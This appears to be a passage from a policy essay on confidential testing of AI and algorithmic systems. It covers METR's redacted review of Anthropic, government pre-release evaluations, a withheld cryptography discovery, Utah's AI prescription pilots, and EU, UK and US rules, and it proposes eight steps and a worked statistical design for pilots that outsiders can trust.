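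There are reasons to give METR some trust. It disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions, marked where they mattered, and had just published a correction that the company might not have welcomed. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but that would be more reassuring if the finding were purely embarrassing. A company preparing to sell shares may like investors to know that it is improving quickly. METR also worked from records and interviews that Anthropic supplied, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

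### Why stronger rights did not mean more redactions

A reader could not have predicted from the contract alone which METR reports would lose evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic removed nothing. Earlier in the year, METR had examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

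The most likely explanation is that Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only a report Anthropic had already written, while the November team saw training data, forecasts and scores for unreleased models. Evaluators with deeper access can report more that a company will want to remove. Few or no redactions may therefore mean that a developer is open, or that it showed its evaluators little worth hiding.

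The November assessment was not a fair test of Anthropic's newest terms either, because METR started work in August, two months before Anthropic announced them, and the company could redact any non-public information. The newest terms' narrower categories for redaction might have let METR publish more of the evidence. But they still cover the design of Anthropic's models, so the most informative parts might have been redacted anyway.

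### The reasons for secrecy and the replies to them

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything its evaluators see because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It gave both commercial and safety grounds for the November redactions, explaining that the missing details could help other developers go faster. The safety reason is consistent with its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing details that speed it up could put the public at greater risk.

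A company that cared only about its lead over competitors would redact the same paragraphs as one that cared only about safety, so outsiders can't infer the motive from what was removed.

Unlike some critics, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions in METR's report as a condition of getting it at all, though he would have preferred fewer. In his commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. In principle, this addresses the worry about rivals, because the full version would go to legislators rather than to competing developers.

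A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing evidence. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused by letter to give it either the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The letter does not explain why members couldn't read the report in confidence. Sharing it that way would have risked a leak, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took a similar risk when it showed classified details of its benefit-advance model to the Independent Monitoring Authority.

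### Governments as testers

Governments are more independent of developers than a nonprofit that needs an invitation, but they too have gained early access mainly through agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024 and published the results. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

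CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations. This may be sensible, since a detailed account of how a model attacks computer networks could help attackers. But the public can't tell whether CAISI found serious problems in 20 of the 40 models or in none. Findings that a developer fixed before release are the most likely to go unpublished, yet they are the best evidence that government testing works.

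The British institute has shown that a government can publish a useful, independent measure of a model's ability and limits without publishing instructions for an attack. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three out of ten attempts. It warned that the simulation had no active defenders, so the result might not apply to a well-protected network.

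In another approach, both sides keep secrets. AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google was not allowed to see, without access to the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score for Gemini. Hiding the questions improved the test because Google couldn't prepare its model for them. The test was well designed, but the public never saw the result, and withholding the score didn't make the test more accurate.

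### Confirming a discovery without publishing it

Some withheld findings are easier to confirm than METR's. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that while testing unreleased models each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

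Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. This makes the claim harder to dismiss as advertising, because the agency employs people who can judge such work and doesn't depend on either company for access to its next model.

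That confirmation covers only part of the story:

| Claim | What outsiders can rely on |
|---|---|
| The weakness is real and new | The British agency's confirmation |
| It affects cryptography in use today | The British agency's confirmation |
| There is no immediate threat | Both companies and the British agency, with no public evidence |
| AI models did most of the work | The companies' word |
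| The two companies found the same weakness | Nothing, because neither has described what it found |

An agency can check a mathematical argument without knowing who or what produced it. Its confirmation is therefore good evidence about the cryptography but much weaker evidence about the models, which a limited release is meant to test.

Secrecy about the details also caused alarm. With no algorithms named, people had to guess which systems were at risk, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. The Financial Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Ruling out the most important systems from the start might have prevented some of the alarm, though each exclusion would also have helped attackers narrow their search.

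Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published separate results on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers. The publication included proofs that a computer can check, so nobody had to take the mathematics on trust. A panel of cryptographers assessed the main result and found that the attack did not break the new American standards, which is why Anthropic could publish it.

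If the withheld attack is practical, the company could prove it without revealing the method. An outsider could encrypt a random message with an affected algorithm, and the company could show that it can break the encryption by decrypting the message within a week. This wouldn't work for a weakness that still takes centuries to exploit. It also wouldn't work for METR's estimate, because no single answer would prove that a company's research had doubled in speed, so somebody has to examine the records.

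### How far the comparison with public agencies goes

In all these cases, evaluators depend on records they don't control. Baltimore's police kept such poor records in 2016 that nobody could evaluate the flights properly. Anthropic's records are far better, but the company could decline METR's individual requests for records. Even an honest, careful evaluator in either position can reach the wrong answer because they never received a relevant record.

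Selective reporting also looks similar at the Department for Work and Pensions and Anthropic, neither of which had to invent anything. The department announced that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination but left out the disparities it had found. Anthropic announced that its speed-up was below two but left out that it might be two or more.

The people who bear the risk are also missing from most of this evidence. METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers, and OpenAI's assessors will talk to OpenAI's researchers. Assessors can estimate the chance that a model will cause harm, but they can't tell what chance the public would accept, just as Amsterdam could not have answered its Participation Council with a table of error rates. Selected users can't speak for the public either, especially when nearly all of them work in computer security, as in Project Glasswing.

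The comparison fails on consent, because METR's staff and Sora's artists knew they were testing something and could quit, while a claimant in a welfare pilot can quit only by giving up the money. Testers who know the terms can also warn readers about them, which is how the public learned that most of METR's best evidence was missing. No claimant in Michigan could have attached a similar warning to the state's fraud figures. Sydney's early users in India were more like the claimants, since they were using a search engine and had not signed up to judge an unreleased model.

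Developers also announced most of these programmes, so outsiders know whom to question. British MPs could demand the redacted evidence because METR had disclosed that it existed. New Orleans councillors, by contrast, had never heard of the software, so they couldn't ask about it.

The greatest difference is the danger of publishing details. If a welfare agency reveals too much about its fraud model, some people may cheat it until it changes the model. If a developer publishes a working attack on widely used encryption, criminals may be able to read other people's messages, and nobody can take the method back. This justifies more secrecy about the attack than about the fraud model, but not about everything learned in the same tests. The secrecy should become less necessary as organisations replace the weak algorithms, and Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to finish replacing theirs in the first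 half of 2027. In its letter to MPs, Anthropic gave no date after which the evidence missing from METR's report might be safe to publish.

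## How to run a confidential pilot that outsiders can trust

Before METR started work, when neither side knew what the report would contain, Anthropic and METR could have agreed on a date for reviewing the redactions. Promises made that early are easier to believe. A man who tells his neighbours after a football match that he had predicted the score gives them no reason to trust him. But if he hands one of them his prediction in a sealed envelope before the match, he can keep it secret and still prove afterwards what it was. An operator can do much the same with a pilot.

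### Eight steps, in order

| Step | Error it prevents | Sign that the operator skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision that the pilot will inform | Running a trial that can't change anything | The roll-out starts before the results arrive, or the pilot has no end date |
| 2. List each fact to hide, from whom and until when | Hiding more than accuracy requires | One general reason covers everything withheld |
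| 3. Consult representatives of the people affected | Measuring the wrong harm | The operator can't name a change it made or explain why it made none |
| 4. Lodge the measures and stopping rules with an independent body | Picking whichever measure looks best | The main measure first appears alongside the results |
| 5. Log every use | Confusing cases in which staff used the system with cases in which they didn't | Officials can't say how many cases the system affected |
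| 6. Re-check a random sample | Mistaking a lack of complaints for accuracy | The only error rate comes from appeals |
| 7. Provide a route for complaints | Losing corrections that only the people affected can supply | Nobody can tell which complaints involve the system |
| 8. Publish all the results on a fixed date | Reporting only the successes | The date passes, or the report covers fewer measures than the plan |

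A useful statement of the decision includes who will decide, when, and which result would lead to each choice. An agency might write that its director will decide on 1 March whether to replace the old checks with new software, and will keep the old checks unless the software's flags are right more often. If no result would change the director's mind, the agency is preparing a roll-out and doesn't need a pilot.

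The list of hidden facts should give a separate reason and end date for hiding each one. The Department for Work and Pensions withholds 17 fields from its record of the benefit-advance model, including the model's name and version number, and cites the same legal exemption for all of them. It is hard to see how a version number would help a fraudster, but without it outsiders can't tell whether published test results belong to the version now in use.

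The operator has to consult the people affected before it finalizes its measures, because they may care about something the designers haven't thought to count. Claimants might worry less about being flagged than about how many days they will go without money. Their representatives can point this out without seeing the model's features. The operator may reject their advice, as Amsterdam did when its Participation Council told it to stop, but it should write down why.

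The independent body that receives the plan could be an audit office, an ethics committee or a university. If the operator is testing several versions of a system, the plan should list them all. The operator can also publish a digital fingerprint of any document it wants to keep confidential. A standard program turns the document into a string of 64 characters, and changing even a comma produces a different string. When the operator releases the document, anyone can run the program again to check that nobody has altered it. The fingerprint can't prove that the operator followed the plan, or that it didn't write several plans and release the most favorable one, so an independent body still has to hold a copy.

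Each entry in the log should record the date, the software version, its output, whether a staff member saw that output and what they did next. Utah's pilot of AI prescription refills logs every decision for regulators to review, according to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*. With such a log, an auditor can re-check a random sample of cases, including ones the system didn't flag.

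The log also makes complaints more useful. The Department for Work and Pensions writes that people can appeal against its payment decisions in the usual way, "with no distinct process for the model". Claimants therefore don't have to learn a new procedure, but the department can count the appeals that involve the model only if it matches them to its own records. A reference number on each letter would make the matching easy.

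The independent body should have the right to publish the results if the operator misses the publication deadline. The plan and the report should be available side by side so that readers can see whether the report leaves out any planned measure. Registering trials this way probably explains part of the fall in positive results among large heart-disease trials.

### Utah's staged acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. The pilot will last a year and cover only topical treatments, such as creams, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the three stages of medical review that the state has disclosed. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients,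 reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The 3/n rule gives a rough idea of what each stage can establish. If the doctor finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases with none, the limit falls to about 0.6%. At that rate, the software could make up to 60 serious errors in treating 10,000 patients, which may be tolerable if it missed rashes but not if it missed skin cancers.

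If the company updates the software after the 300th patient, the count should start again. The limits cover only errors that a doctor can see at the time of the review. A bad reaction to a cream may appear weeks later, so someone should contact a random sample of patients after a month.

Weekly sampling can be slow to catch a new fault. Say the software treats 200 patients a week and a doctor checks 20 of them. If an update causes a serious error in 2% of cases, it will affect about four patients a week, but the sample has only about one chance in three of including any of them:

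1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

On average, the doctor would not see a bad prescription until three weeks had passed and 12 patients had received one. Checking every case for the first week after an update would usually catch the fault sooner.

The pilot has little reason to hide any of this from patients, because knowing that software chose a cream doesn't change whether it was the right cream. Hiding the software's choice from the reviewing doctor would help, because the doctor may otherwise accept it too readily. In some cases the doctor could look at the patient's photographs and answers, write down a prescription, and only then see the software's recommendation.

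Utah has already published results from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. TechTarget reported that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, and that the doctors who reviewed its recommendations mostly agreed with them. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that those doctors worked for Doctronic, that the sample was small, and that the state has since begun an independent review. Early publication was still useful because it let outsiders see that the company's own doctors had checked the recommendations.

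Accounts of that pilot disagree about how doctors would review the renewals. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors would review prescriptions for the first 250 patients before they went out and for the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that they would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random 10% or so. If reviewers find no errors in 250 renewals of blood-pressure drugs, the upper limit on the error rate for those drugs is 1.2%. If the 250 covers all drugs and only ten of those patients take one class, ten renewals without errors would leave a limit of about 26% for that class. A published plan has to specify whether its review numbers apply to each class of drug or to the whole pilot.

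### What European law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on pilots. Its AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including many in policing and in decisions about welfare benefits. Article 60 lets an operator test such a system on real people before the system meets the requirements for full use. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* dates the start of these testing rules to 2 August 2026. The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, sets several conditions:

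- A national authority must approve the testing plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence (Article 60(4)(b)).
- The test may last six months. The operator can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why (Article 60(4)(f)).
- The people tested must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted (Article 60(4)(i) and 60(5)).
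- Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output (Article 60(4)(k)).
- The operator must report serious incidents and the final outcome to the authority (Article 60(7) and 60(8)).

*Article 61* also requires that, before agreeing, people be told how to ask for a decision to be reversed and be given a contact for questions and the test's identification number, which they can quote in a complaint.

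Consent protects people but can spoil a test of fraud detection, because those who plan to cheat can refuse. If 50 of 1,000 claimants are cheating, and 90% of the honest claimants agree to take part but only 40% of the cheats do, the test will include 855 honest people and 20 cheats. The agency will find a fraud rate of 2.3% when the true rate is 5%.

Law enforcement bodies can run a test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people tested, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. This appears to permit a silent test like Edmonton's and to rule out a trial in which an alert leads to an arrest. Any auditor would have to finish re-checking cases before the police deleted the data.

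The public learns little from the Act's register of tests. Under Article 71, only the authorities can see an entry unless the operator agrees to publish it. According to ai-act-law.eu, an ordinary entry contains an identification number, the names of those running the test, a description of the system, a summary of the plan, and any suspension or termination. Police, migration and border authorities use a secure section that omits the summary of the plan, according to Article 49(4) as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Public authorities generally have to register a high-risk system publicly before full use, but that duty doesn't cover pilots. The operator doesn't have to publish the test results either.

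Under Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act, anyone can complain to the authority about a breach, and people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role (text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know that the police have tested software on them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July. It extended Article 60 to more products, such as medical devices, but did not change the rules on consent and confidential registration. It also postponed the main duties for full use of systems on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027, and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

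Because of its timetable, the Act may impose fewer duties over the next year on a welfare agency that puts a model straight into use than on one that tests the model first. This gives agencies a reason to skip the test, and an agency that didn't want to ask for consent could call its trial a deployment. Data protection law would still apply.

### British and American rules

British government policy, though not statute, requires central government departments to publish a transparency record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The policy doesn't bind police forces or local councils, and departments can withhold information that they could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act.

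For the benefit-advance model, the Department for Work and Pensions relies on section 31 of that Act, which covers information likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Section 31 also requires a department to weigh the public interest in disclosure, but the department doesn't explain in the record how it did this for any of the 17 fields. It published the record on 16 December 2025, too late for the pilot and more than three years after first disclosing that it was trying out the model.

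In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum to federal agencies, M-25-21, exempts certified pilots from all its minimum practices for high-impact AI. These include an impact assessment, a way to appeal and public consultation, so a federal pilot can lawfully omit two of the eight steps. The memorandum also sets no fixed limit on a pilot's length, whereas the EU sets one of six months.

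Local rules are sometimes stricter. The model law that the ACLU promotes for police surveillance technology requires public input and approval by elected representatives of both the technology's use and the rules for operating it. New Orleans had no such law when its police started using Palantir's software. The council normally had to approve purchases, but that requirement didn't apply because Palantir had presented the software as a gift.

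Chapter 9.64 of the municipal code in Oakland, California, requires city departments to get the council's approval before accepting surveillance technology as a donation, using it in a new way or making an agreement to use information from someone else's system. A similar rule in New Orleans would have covered Palantir's gift and probably a formal agreement with Project NOLA, but it might not cover officers who sign up for alerts on their own phones.

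In March 2024, by contrast, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it to the city's elected board. Both of Baltimore's trials lasted less than a year, so San Francisco's police could finish a pilot of that length before the board had a policy to vote on.

### A worked design for a fraud model

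A hypothetical British welfare agency wants to know whether a new model detects fraudulent claims better than its staff do. It expects 120,000 claims between September and February, and its director will decide on 1 April whether the model should take over.

The agency assigns half the claims at random to the model and half to staff working as before. Each method may flag 3,000 claims. Investigators examine all 6,000 flagged claims and 500 chosen at random from the 114,000 unflagged ones. They do not know why any claim was selected. Nobody loses a payment until an investigator has made a decision.

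The agency tells all claimants about the pilot. This may deter some would-be cheats, but should affect both halves equally. Claimant representatives ask the agency to count how many days honest people wait for their money, and the agency adds this to its plan.

The main measure is the share of flags that investigators confirm as fraud. If they confirm 36% of the model's flags and 30% of the staff's, the difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of:

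√(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 3,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

The model's true advantage is then probably between about 4 and 8 points. The agency also has to report that the model flagged 1,920 honest people and the staff flagged 2,100. If 10 of the 500 sampled unflagged claims prove fraudulent, the two methods together missed roughly 2,300 frauds, with a plausible range of about 1,100 to 4,200.

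Each month, an auditor from outside the agency re-checks 50 refusals from each half. The agency must suspend the model if seven or more of the 50 from the model's half were wrong. If 5% of the model's refusals are wrong, chance alone would trigger the rule in about one month in 85, which gives about a 7% chance of a suspension at some point in the pilot. If 20% are wrong, the rule would trigger in about nine months out of ten. The agency chose seven because a lower number would cause too many false alarms and a higher one would let a bad model run for longer.

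| Information | Who has it during the pilot | When the public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's existence, dates, measures, stopping rule and complaints route | Everyone | Before the first claim |
| A fingerprint of the model's code | Everyone | Before the first claim |
| Which method flagged a particular claim | The auditor and the staff who keep the log | Never, but the claimant learns it once the investigator has decided |
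| Running totals | The auditor | 1 April |
| Final results, including failures and any suspension | The auditor | 1 April, with a second report on appeals a year later |
| The model's features and threshold | The designers and the auditor | When the agency retires the model, with a yearly review of whether it could publish more |

The running totals stay confidential because an investigator who read that the model was ahead might guess which claims it had flagged. The second report is needed because many appeals will still be undecided on 1 April.

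A developer could adapt this design for a limited release of an AI model. It would file a list of the versions it planned to test, log its partners' use, and publish the number of uses and serious failures on a fixed date. It could keep a newly discovered attack method confidential until most of the affected organisations had patched their software, and ask the evaluator to review that decision every three months. The random comparison would be harder to copy, because vetted partners don't resemble the public.

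### Costs and objections

The comparison costs money if the model works. In the invented agency, investigators confirm 1,080 frauds in the model's half and 900 in the staff's, so using the model for every claim might have caught another 180. At £600 per fraud, keeping half the claims under the old method would cost the agency £108,000. That seems a reasonable price, given that Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check and still wasn't certain whether the tool was better than the city's caseworkers.

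The checks also increase the caseload by nearly a fifth, adding 500 unflagged claims and 600 re-checks by the auditor to the 6,000 flagged claims. Most of the 500 people chosen at random will have done nothing wrong, and some will resent the intrusion. The agency can reduce the burden by asking employers for payslips before it considers home visits.

An operator that needs to start urgently can add some safeguards after the pilot begins. A company that finds a dangerous software flaw, for example, may need to give defenders a new model this week and have no time for six months of preparation. It can still start a log and lodge a one-page plan on the first day, then add an auditor and a complaints route within weeks. A welfare agency that has already used its old checks for ten years has less reason to start before all these safeguards are in place.

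Telling more people the confidential details makes a leak more likely. If 20 people know the model's features and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 40 people it is about 33%. Claimant representatives therefore shouldn't receive the features, and the auditor should read them on the agency's premises. A leak should do less damage if the agency has announced the pilot, since a journalist who obtains the list of features can't report that the agency hid the whole trial.

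Fraudsters may learn something from the published material, but knowing the stopping rule or the date of the results won't help them get a claim approved. The agency's own staff have more opportunity to game the plan. They could define a "serious error" so narrowly that hardly anything counts, or rush through 100 easy cases to reach the next stage. The auditor should therefore approve the definitions before the pilot starts and check that the early cases resemble the later ones.

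Finding an auditor who doesn't depend on the agency, in the way that METR depends on Anthropic for access, is harder. A legislature's audit office could choose and pay the auditor, and the contract could forbid the agency to dismiss the auditor before the final report. An auditor who hopes for more government work may still be too lenient. The audit office could test for this by having a second auditor judge 50 of the same cases without seeing the first one's answers, then publishing how often the two agreed.
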